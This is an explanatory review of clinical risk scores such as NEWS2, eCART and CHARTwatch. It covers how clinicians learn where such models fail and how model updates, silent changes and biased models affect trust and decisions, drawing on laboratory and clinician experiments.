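# How clinicians learn what to expect of a risk score, and what happens when the model behind it is changed

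## Risk scores, mental models and the reasons models are changed

A clinical risk score is a number from a formula or statistical model that estimates how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, such as sepsis, a sudden worsening on the ward, readmission after discharge, or death. Hospitals use these scores to decide whom to examine first, whom to move to intensive care and who needs extra support at home. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Among hospitals with any predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health record. The people who rely on a score therefore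 often work for a different organisation from those who can change it.

Staff can calculate the simplest scores without a computer. NEWS2, the early warning score that the health service in England has adopted, uses six routine measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness or new confusion. Staff give each measurement points according to how far it is from normal, add up the points, and add two more if the patient needs supplemental oxygen, as the Royal College of Physicians explains in *The National Early Warning Score*. On the chart in the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. A team with critical care skills should come if the total is 7 or more.

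eCARTv5, a machine-learning score for ward patients, is at the other end. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 97 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs and their trends, nursing assessments, age and the time of day. Each time a new observation enters the record, the software estimates the chance that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours, and rescales that chance to a score from 0 to 100. The score is not the patient's percentage risk. In hospitals that had played no part in building the model, only 9% of scores of 93 or higher preceded a death or transfer within a day, so a nurse who read 93 as a 93% chance of deterioration would overestimate the risk about tenfold.

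Clinicians may never see the risk score itself. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, CHARTwatch recalculates risk every hour and sorts patients into high, medium and low groups. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that physicians' team phones receive an alert when a patient becomes high risk, and that the physicians' sign-out tool displays every patient's group. Charge nurses get an emailed list twice a day, which they use to match experienced nurses with the sickest patients. *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* describes a hospital where the ward overview shows a red icon for patients in the top 5% of predicted delirium risk, a yellow one for the next 10%, and nothing for the rest. At Duke University Hospital, the sepsis model feeds a web application that lists patients, according to *Integrating a Machine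 Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

How a risk score is delivered affects what clinicians do and what they can learn about the model. Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, cite evidence that automated alerts raised timely bedside attendance from 67% to 96% for patients with an early warning score above 5. But a doctor who receives only alerts sees the model's output only for patients above the cut-off, and so has little chance to learn how the model behaves below it.

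### Four ways to describe how good a score is

The usual headline figure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Given a pair of patients, one who has the outcome and one who does not, it is the probability that the model scores the first higher, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.895, which means that the patient about to deteriorate had the higher score in about nine out of ten such pairs. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the record vendor Epic, is the most widely available score of its kind and had an AUROC of 0.808, or about eight in ten.

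Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a thought experiment about ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then have an estimate that counts against advanced surgery.

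Someone must also choose the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies a clinician, and that choice determines how many false alarms the hospital accepts. In a surgical example from Van Calster and colleagues, a surgeon who operates extensively whenever the predicted risk of malignancy is 10% or more accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. At a threshold of 5%, the surgeon accepts up to nineteen. At St. Michael's, clinicians asked for roughly two false alerts per true one, and the CHARTwatch team set its threshold accordingly.

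The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, is probably closest to what clinicians experience day to day. When Edelson and colleagues set the threshold of the Epic Deterioration Index at 41, the positive predictive value was 6.3%, meaning that about one reading in sixteen at that level was followed within 24 hours by a death or a transfer to intensive care.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

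People who work with a score for months form beliefs about what it does and when it is right or wrong. These working beliefs are their mental model of the score. With it, they are trying to capture the model's error boundary, which separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, warns against confusing this with the decision boundary, which separates the patients a model labels high-risk from those it labels low-risk. Bansal gives the example of a hypothetical readmission model that fails for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has noticed only the failures among older patients has a mental model that is half right.

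Doctors may find it hard to learn when a model fails, because they and the model work from different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, which the record omits, while the model's inputs may include this morning's laboratory trends, which the doctor hasn't read. Two patients who seem alike to the doctor can therefore differ in the model's inputs, which makes its failures look random to the doctor.

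Occasionally someone publishes part of a score's error boundary. NEWS2 treats supplemental oxygen as a yes-or-no item, so a COVID-19 patient already on oxygen can need rapidly increasing amounts with little change in the score. The Royal College of Physicians warned staff about this and told them to call a senior clinician for any increase in oxygen requirement, whatever the total score.

Trust is the belief that a tool can be depended on for a given kind of case, while reliance is the behaviour of following its output or overriding it. A nurse can doubt an alert and still follow it because the protocol requires that. Pou-Prom and colleagues measured reliance when they counted how many CHARTwatch alerts led to vital-sign checks every four hours. That count could rise without anyone's opinion of the model changing.

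Clinicians can harm patients by relying on a model too much, which means following it where it is wrong, or too little, which means overriding it where it is right. As an example of too much reliance, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite computer-aided mammography, which looked helpful in preliminary studies until some later analyses found that radiologists using it detected disease less well. Edelson and colleagues note that an early warning score that raises no alert can likewise give ward staff a false sense of security. When there are fifteen false alarms for every true one, staff may understandably get into the habit of ignoring alerts, but they then miss the true one, and late escalation of care is associated with higher mortality and longer stays. Appropriate reliance means following the model where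 it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. It leads to good team performance, meaning the quality of the decisions that clinician and model reach together, and it requires a mental model that matches the error boundary reasonably well.

### Why hospitals change a model

Deployed models usually perform worse over time because of dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or data recording that makes the training data unrepresentative. *dashi* (2026), a paper about software for detecting such shifts, describes three forms. The mix of patients or tests can change while the relationship between a patient's features and the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital begins to serve an older population. The outcome itself can become more or less common, as infections do with the seasons. The relationship between features and outcome can also change, for instance when a new treatment means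 that patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes than before. Finlayson and colleagues give an example of this third form, a cardiovascular risk model in England that became miscalibrated over the years, most plausibly because doctors had started prescribing statins. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that such miscalibration leads to systematic over- or under-treatment.

The effect can be large. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes a sepsis model that researchers built on the inputs of Epic's commercial model and tested on a decade of hospital records. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Because this was a research reconstruction, the figures don't describe the vendor's product as any hospital ran it, but they show how far a sepsis model can decay if it isn't updated. Many hospitals may not notice such a decline. *Adoption of Machine Learning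 in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored models after introducing them.

Decay aside, hospitals also change models because they have acquired new kinds of data and want to use them. Sometimes the old score was never very good. In the Yale comparison, NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, and a hospital that read this might reasonably look for a replacement.

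### Five kinds of change

An update is any change to a deployed score, and the kinds of update differ in what they do to a user's expectations.

Even retraining on the same inputs, which seems the most harmless change, can alter which patients a model gets wrong. The developer fits the same type of model again on newer or larger data, and the screen looks as it did before. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that the standard training objective penalises a model according to the true outcome and the confidence of its prediction, without reference to the previous version. A new mistake on a patient whom the old model got right therefore carries the same penalty as a mistake on a patient whom the old model also got wrong. Retraining a clinical model carries a further risk, which Pou-Prom and colleagues raise as an unsolved problem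 for systems like CHARTwatch. If alerts work, some high-risk patients receive prompt care and recover. The records then contain very sick people with good outcomes, and a model fitted to those records may rate the next such patient as safe.

Adding an input raises a different problem, because only some patients have the new data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, study emergency department models that gain laboratory results. Fitting the new model also re-estimates the weights on the old inputs, and an input that carries some of the same information as the laboratory tests can lose weight. The new weights apply even to patients who have had no tests, so two untested patients can swap places in the ranking although nobody has learned anything new about either. Both also compete for places on the alert list with tested patients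 whose scores have gone up.

Changing the alert threshold changes when clinicians are alerted but leaves the model itself the same. When Edelson and colleagues raised the cut-off of the Epic Deterioration Index from 41 to 54, alerts were right more than twice as often, with the positive predictive value rising from 6.3% to 14.5%. The share of patients who triggered an alert during their stay fell from 33.5% to 10.5%. But the index flagged only 53.7% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, down from 82.0%. The absence of an alert, which had been fairly good evidence to a nurse that a patient was stable, is much weaker evidence after such a change.

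Replacing the model can change what a score means. The first version of eCART that hospitals used, eCARTv2, had alert thresholds of 21 and 35, while eCARTv5 has thresholds of 93 and 97. A score of 40 used to indicate high risk but is now unremarkable. eCARTv5 is clearly better by AUROC, at 0.834 against 0.775 across 1.8 million admissions, though eCARTv2 was marginally ahead (0.812 against 0.807) in one of the three health systems that Churpek and colleagues studied.

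The remaining kind is a change in the data feed that nobody intended as an update. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes a sepsis model's decline at Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to the hospital's 2015 switch to a new system of diagnosis codes and its acquisition of several hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues describe an intensive-care mortality model whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital changed to data management software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. St. Michael's adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, while CHARTwatch was still on a trial run that no clinician saw, and the CHARTwatch team rescaled the values before launch.

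A silent update is a change to a score that nobody tells its users about. Accidents in the data feed are almost always silent, at least at first, because there was no decision to announce.

### A better model and a worse decision

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical doctor who uses a model that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She uses its predictions to help decide whom to enrol in a support programme that is expensive but likely to prevent readmissions. After a year she knows the model's strengths well, including that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a new model that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps following the advice for elderly patients when she should now check it, and some of them get the wrong decision.

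A doctor who followed the model in every case would have gained from the replacement, with her decisions going from 95% to 98% right. The doctor in the story is vulnerable to the change because she learned where to rely on the tool, as a careful user should. How much she loses depends on how many elderly patients she sees and how well she was correcting the old model elsewhere. She would have avoided this loss with what Bansal and colleagues call a compatible update, one that stays right wherever the old model was right.

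The story is hypothetical. On a real ward, a more accurate model would lead the clinicians using it to worse decisions only if three things were true. Clinicians must learn where a model fails and act on that knowledge. Real updates must introduce new errors where the old model was reliable. And any warning about the change must come too late or not at all.

Different kinds of study test different parts of this process. In a laboratory game, researchers can change the model halfway through and measure the effect on players' results. This establishes cause and effect, but only for people who aren't doctors and errors that follow invented rules. Experiments that give clinicians right and wrong advice involve the relevant people, but a set of test cases doesn't reproduce a year of using one tool. Interviews and usage logs can cover that year, but researchers don't control when the model is right.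 To study whether updates introduce errors in cases where clinicians had reason to trust the old model, researchers can simulate updates on stored patient records and use mathematical measures of how much of the old behaviour survives. No clinicians take part, so these studies can't show whether the errors would mislead them. Records of real changes cover the clinicians, the patients and the update together, but the update's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes the hospital made that year.

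## Laboratory experiments: learning where a model fails, then having it changed

Researchers have mostly used non-medical games and quizzes to study whether people learn where a model fails, and how much worse they perform when those failures change. Bansal and colleagues explain that in a real workplace, researchers have little control over the model's errors, and the results may mostly reflect how much each expert already knows about the job. They therefore built CAJA, a web-based game in which no player can be an expert.

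The player works on an assembly line. Box-like objects come past one at a time, and she labels each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommends a label. She can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. The game then shows her what she has won or lost.

Bansal and colleagues generated the correct labels at random, so players can't learn to recognise a defective object. They can only learn which objects Marvin gets wrong. In one version, for example, Marvin is wrong about every blue, square object and right about all the others. Players see each object's colour, shape and size, but at the start they don't know which of these predict Marvin's mistakes.

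Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and computing earns nothing. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. When Marvin is right about 80% of objects, a player who accepts every answer earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as a player who computes every answer. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts the 80% of answers that are right and computes the rest, which earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

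### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the game to find out what makes an error boundary easy or hard to learn. For each version, they hired 25 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, leaving about 19 players. This cutoff probably also excluded some people who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well the average player does.

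On average, players came closer to the best possible play as the rounds went by, but this learning can be uneven. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, one worker started overriding Marvin on small red circles only. She lost money on small blue circles more than once before she learned to override those too, and then she made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, she treated all small circles alike. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Her early belief was too narrow, but a player can also form one that is too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small shapes. That mistake is probably harder to notice, because the player gives up 4 cents on each small square and never sees a loss.

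Players scored higher when a single rule described Marvin's errors (red squares) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). Bansal's imagined readmission model is the harder kind, because it has separate failures among older and younger patients. Scores also generally fell as the researchers showed more features of each object, since players then had more possible rules to consider. But adding a condition to a single rule raised scores when the number of features stayed the same. Small red squares are rarer than red squares, so Marvin made fewer errors.

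Random errors were a more serious obstacle. In two versions Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule but wrong about only some of the objects inside it, 85% in one version and 70% in the other. In the 70% version, fewer than half of the players trusted Marvin in many of the rounds where it was right. Still, in both versions the share of players who chose the best action rose with time and eventually reached 100%. In a third version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the rule and about 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

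The payoffs explain some of this. With errors on both sides, accepting an object outside the rule earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, down from 4, and loses 16 cents about one time in seven. A player who has just lost 16 cents can't tell whether she was unlucky or has the wrong rule.

Real risk scores are more like this last version than the clean ones. They both raise false alarms and miss patients, and their errors can seem random to doctors. If the CAJA result carries over, clinicians will learn a real score's error boundary slowly, and perhaps only roughly. That would weaken the story of the doctor who knew after a year that she could trust her readmission model on elderly patients. An update may also do less damage than in that story, because a clinician who never learned where the old model failed has no precise expectations for the new one to violate. The harm should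 be greatest where a failure or a strength is simple enough for staff to have noticed, such as NEWS2's insensitivity to rising oxygen needs.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy should take the one with more predictable errors, and that a slightly less accurate model may sometimes be the better choice. The first recommendation follows directly from their results, but the second depends on how much accuracy the developer gives up and how well users learn in practice where the model fails.

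### Moving the errors halfway through

In the update experiment, each game had 150 rounds, and Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after round 75. They divided the players into three groups. For the first group, Marvin's errors became rarer but followed the same rule as before. The second group got a compatible update, in which Marvin might go from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. They compared all three groups with games in which Marvin never changed.

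The payoffs show how much a player could lose if she learned the old rule perfectly and kept following it. The table gives average earnings, in cents per object, for the two extreme cases.

| What the player does | Before the update (80% right) | After it, all errors inside the old error region (85% right) | After it, all errors where she had learned to accept (85% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
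| Keeps to the old rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows the current rule perfectly | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In the worst case she still accepts 80 of every 100 objects, but Marvin is now right on 65 of them and wrong on 15. She earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, or $0.002, down from $0.032. A player who had learned nothing and accepted everything would now earn five times as much. Between the two extremes, each additional 1% of objects on which Marvin makes an error she doesn't expect lowers her earnings by 0.2 cents per object. Once such errors reach 11% of objects, she earns no more than the player who learned nothing.

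She can learn the new rule, but she gains little by it. With perfect knowledge of the improved Marvin, she would earn 3.4 cents per object, only 0.2 more than before the update, while each object she handles by the old rule costs her 3 cents. She therefore needs fifteen objects of perfect play to make up for each one she handles the old way. To break even over the 75 remaining rounds, she would have to master the new rule within the first four or five. At an error rate of 15%, she would expect to see less than one error in that time. In the worst case, then, even a very quick learner would probably lose from the update.

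The results went in the direction this arithmetic suggests. Players with the incompatible update did worse than players who had no update, although their Marvin was more accurate. Their scores dropped after the change and levelled off again once they had relearned. Compatible updates raised scores. In Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), members of the research team argue from this result that developers should judge an update by how well the human and the AI perform together.

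This is good evidence that where a model's new errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Marvin was equally accurate after both kinds of update, and its new rule had three conditions instead of two both times, so a more complicated rule can't explain why one group gained and the other lost. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere, which depends on the penalty for a wrong decision, how many of the new errors fall in cases where people had learned to trust the model, and how long they use the new one. In the worst case, a player who took 20 rounds to relearn would lose 60 cents and need 300 more rounds to earn them back. CAJA players had only 75 rounds left when the model changed, whereas a hospital may use a new score for years.

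### When nobody reveals the right answer

CAJA players discover each mistake at once. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show how much this immediate feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most conditions was a large language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. During the first four conversations the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

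In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had been right in all four earlier ones switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In those same groups, 90%, 88% and 89% switched, so the adviser's earlier accuracy made almost no difference.

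These two experiments took place at different times, so their results might have differed because the participants did. The third experiment ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made students harder to persuade, because the fifth question was now the one each had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who saw the answers, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% and the always-wrong one 21%. Among those who didn't, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

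Some of these students saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer, with no conversation. A risk score is closer to this than to a debate, because it offers a number with little or no argument. The messages persuaded fewer students than the conversations did, but the pattern was the same. When the correct answers were shown, 25% of students followed a message from an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. When the answers were not shown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

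These students had something simpler to learn than an error boundary. They only had to notice whether the adviser was generally good or generally bad, and the difference was as large as it could be. If people don't act on a difference that large without seeing the right answers, they are unlikely to work out that a model is reliable for one kind of case and unreliable for another.

Participants did notice some difference between the advisers in the second experiment, estimating afterwards that the always-right one had been wrong less often than the other two. They had also resisted false arguments in the first four conversations, which included questions they felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed with them in those conversations, the always-right one persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. Yet by the fifth conversation both were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues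 suggest that participants felt confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A clinician might similarly overrule a score for one patient without becoming any warier of it for the next.

Something similar to what happened to the readmission doctor also happened in the first experiment, on a small scale. For 24 students, the adviser was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, and it persuaded 96% of them. Among the 21 students whose adviser had been right only half the time before arguing for a wrong answer, it persuaded 71%. The students had been least sure of themselves on these questions, which made them easy to sway, but the comparison still suggests that a good record can make the next error harder to catch.

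The experiments have limits that matter for medicine. Participants were not paid more for correct answers, everything took place in one session, and the adviser was deliberately arguing for false answers. Jones and colleagues also point to older studies in which people could judge an adviser without seeing the right answers. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants dated historical events and could identify a poor adviser partly by how implausible the guesses were. A nurse has that kind of knowledge about patients, and she would presumably distrust a score that rated an obviously dying man as low-risk. But people rely on a model most when they know too little to judge a case themselves, which is also when they would struggle to spot a new error without help.

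### Feedback can change trust without teaching the boundary

People who are shown the correct answer after each question can still come to trust an AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 science questions. Participants answered each one, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When a participant disagreed with the AI on the next question, their latest trust rating predicted whether they would switch to its answer. Very high trust led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers, and very low trust led them to reject more of its right ones. The same pattern appeared among doctors making diagnoses.

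This behaviour makes some sense, since a tool that has just been wrong may well be a poor tool. However, people who behave this way treat reliability as a single quantity that goes up or down, and such a belief contains no error boundary. In CAJA, when Marvin is 80% accurate, a player who decides how often to accept its advice by her general level of trust, without regard to the object in front of her, earns nothing on average.

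The same habit could mislead people after an update. If the new model fails on elderly patients, a doctor who notices two or three of these failures may trust it less for all patients and start overriding it on younger ones, for whom it has improved. She would then face the update's new errors without getting its benefits. To counter such swings in trust, Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants reasons to believe the AI when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

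### First impressions and stated accuracy

People have expectations of an adviser before they see its record. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and all the decision-makers saw the correct answers. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the language model guessed correctly. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the language model persuaded 83% of them and the human persuaded 50%. The language model's rate rose only to 90% by the fifth question if its record was perfect, and fell to 55% if its record was mixed. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see errors.

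Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, review earlier experiments by Tolmeijer and colleagues and by Nourani and colleagues, both of which found that a good first impression matters for developing trust. Nourani and colleagues also found that people who knew the subject well kept adjusting their trust as they watched the system perform. Any lasting effect of first impressions may therefore be weaker in clinicians than in laypeople.

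It is unclear whether people treat an updated model as a new tool. If they do, its first few cases will have extra influence on their opinion of it, and an unlucky first week could give it a bad reputation even if it is better overall. Otherwise, they will carry over their opinion of the old model. Wang and Yin also mention that novices may expect an AI to correct its mistakes and improve by itself. Such users might initially trust any update more than they trusted the old version.

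Hospitals can also tell staff how accurate a model is. According to the studies that Jones and colleagues review, people rely more on a system when its stated accuracy is higher and when they have seen it perform better. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't help a user find the error boundary. A CAJA player who heard that Marvin's accuracy had risen from 80% to 85% could work out that accepting all its advice had become slightly profitable. If she already had a good rule for when to accept it, the announcement would give her no reason to revise that rule, and might make her more comfortable accepting the advice that now costs her money.

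General warnings don't seem to be enough either. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically about its advice. Even so, 89% of the students who never saw the right answers followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four.

### Noticing that a model has changed

A CAJA player notices a harmful update because she starts losing money. Without such a signal, people may not notice even a large change. Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested this in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) with software that takes a portrait from the American Civil War and searches for other photographs of the same person. Each of 252 online participants ran eight searches. The researchers randomly assigned each search to either a face-recognition model that Microsoft released in 2017 or its much better 2021 successor. After every search but the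 first, the participant had to say whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

The older model returned 378 candidate photographs on average and the newer one 20, and the newer one was far better at putting correct matches near the top. Despite these differences, participants were right in only 48.87% of their 1,764 judgements about whether the model had changed, slightly worse than guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when there had been one and 62% of the time when there hadn't, so they tended to report changes but could not tell when one had happened.

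They relied on how accurate the model seemed and made little use of the number of candidates, though the screen displayed that number for both searches. Relying on apparent accuracy probably misled them, because nearly every search involved a new portrait, and a difficult portrait makes a good model look bad. Hospital staff have the same problem, since the patients on a ward change from week to week and a run of unusual cases can look like a change in the score.

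Noticing the change was easier for the participants than for staff facing a silent update, because they knew the model might change and were watching for it. It was harder in that eight searches gave them little sense of what was normal, whereas a nurse who has used one score for a year has a much better baseline. The participants did rate the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which model they were using. People may therefore form a fair impression of a new model over many cases without knowing when it arrived.

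### New explanations for the same advice

Some software shows the reasons for a prediction, and an update can change those reasons without changing the prediction. To study this effect separately, Wang and Yin asked participants to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous, with advice from a model that highlighted the two features that had counted most towards its prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Everyone got the same advice on the next 15 mushrooms, but the highlighted features differed between groups. One group saw the features that the old model would have highlighted. In another group about half of the features matched, and in a third almost none did.

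Wang and Yin produced one of the new models by retraining the old one mostly on mushrooms with smooth caps. Cap texture then hardly varied in the training data, so the model could learn little from it and seldom highlighted it. A hospital that retrained a model on an unusually uniform set of patients might accidentally make a familiar risk factor disappear from the explanations in the same way.

Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable sign that this affected how often they followed the model. Wang and Yin then ran a similar experiment about loan defaults, a subject on which laypeople have opinions. Participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the new explanations fitted their prior beliefs better than the old ones had, and less when they fitted worse. Again, there was no reliable change in how often they followed the model's advice.

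The participants never learned whether the model was right, so they had to judge the update in other ways. Wang and Yin's analysis suggests that the new explanations affected trust partly by changing how accurate people thought the model was, even though every group received the same advice. Doctors have far stronger prior beliefs about sepsis than laypeople have about loans, so they might welcome an update because its listed reasons look medically sensible, or complain about one because they don't. Neither reaction would be strong evidence of whether the predictions had improved. Because Wang and Yin kept the advice the same, their experiments can't show whether changed explanations would help people find new errors.

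### From players to clinicians

In most ways, learning is easier in CAJA than in a hospital. In the first 75 rounds, a player can expect to see about 15 errors, each moments after her decision. A doctor whose readmission model is 95% accurate would need about 300 discharges to see as many, and if the outcome is readmission within 30 days, she has to wait up to a month for each one. She may never hear about patients who go to another hospital. Her own actions also make the model's errors harder to identify, because when a patient joins the support programme and stays well, the warning may have been a false alarm or the programme may have prevented a readmission.

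Greater accuracy makes the problem worse, because her outdated belief about the model can last longer when she sees fewer errors that would correct it. When the model becomes 98% accurate, its errors fall from one patient in 20 to one in 50. Even if all of those errors are now among the elderly patients on whom she trusts it, she will see only about five in her next 250 discharges.

Unlike the players, clinicians understand the task, work with a score for months or years, and can compare notes with colleagues. But they have no equivalent of the compute button. A doctor who overrides a model must rely on her own judgement, which takes time and may be wrong, so she has more reason than a CAJA player to keep accepting advice she has begun to doubt.

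The consequences of a mistake are different too. CAJA's payoffs make accepting advice worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time about that kind of object. A nurse can sensibly respond to alerts that are right one time in sixteen, because checking on a patient takes minutes and missing a deterioration can be fatal. Her equivalent of accepting a wrong answer is leaving a deteriorating patient alone because the score is low. An update would therefore be dangerous if it stopped flagging patients in a group she had learned not to worry about, whereas one that only moved false alarms from one group to another would waste some of her time.

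How soon staff could correct such a belief depends on the outcome the score predicts. If a patient with a low deterioration score goes to intensive care that night, the ward team will usually know by morning, and a few such cases might make them suspicious. This feedback is slower and noisier than in CAJA but similar in kind. With a score for readmission or for death months after discharge, the staff who relied on it may never learn the outcome, and their position is closer to that of the students who followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

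## Experiments in which clinicians receive right and wrong model advice

Unlike the CAJA players, clinicians know medicine, so they can check a model's output against a patient's X-ray or laboratory results and may see that it doesn't fit before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers have tested how well clinicians spot such errors by giving them vignettes (descriptions of patients) together with advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

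### A model with a built-in bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the main test of whether clinicians notice errors that follow a pattern. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients in 13 American states. Each read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged the first two patients unaided. For the next six, they saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three.

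One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the researchers had trained it to recognise age from X-rays and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Models can learn similar shortcuts by accident from hospital records. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female lowers the risk.

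Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments without a model's help. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). Each clinician made three assessments per patient and nine in total with the biased model, so the bias led to about one extra wrong assessment per clinician. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

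The loss in accuracy is nearly four times the gain. If these averages applied to a ward, a model that was biased for more than about one patient in five would make the clinicians there less accurate overall, though that figure is very uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. An update could plausibly improve a model for most patients and still do net harm on a ward where many people are over 80.

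About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had counted most towards the prediction. Regulators have hoped that such explanations would let doctors catch a model's mistakes. The heatmap covered relevant parts of the lungs when the ordinary model was used, but covered the bones when the age-based model was used, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. Clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points. The difference between the two groups was 2.3 points in favour of the explanations (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all.

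Part of the reason may be that clinicians didn't know what to look for. Two-thirds of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Someone unaware of this might take a bright patch over the spine for a quirk of the software. Explanations can also make advice more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that laypeople were more likely to accept advice that came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right.

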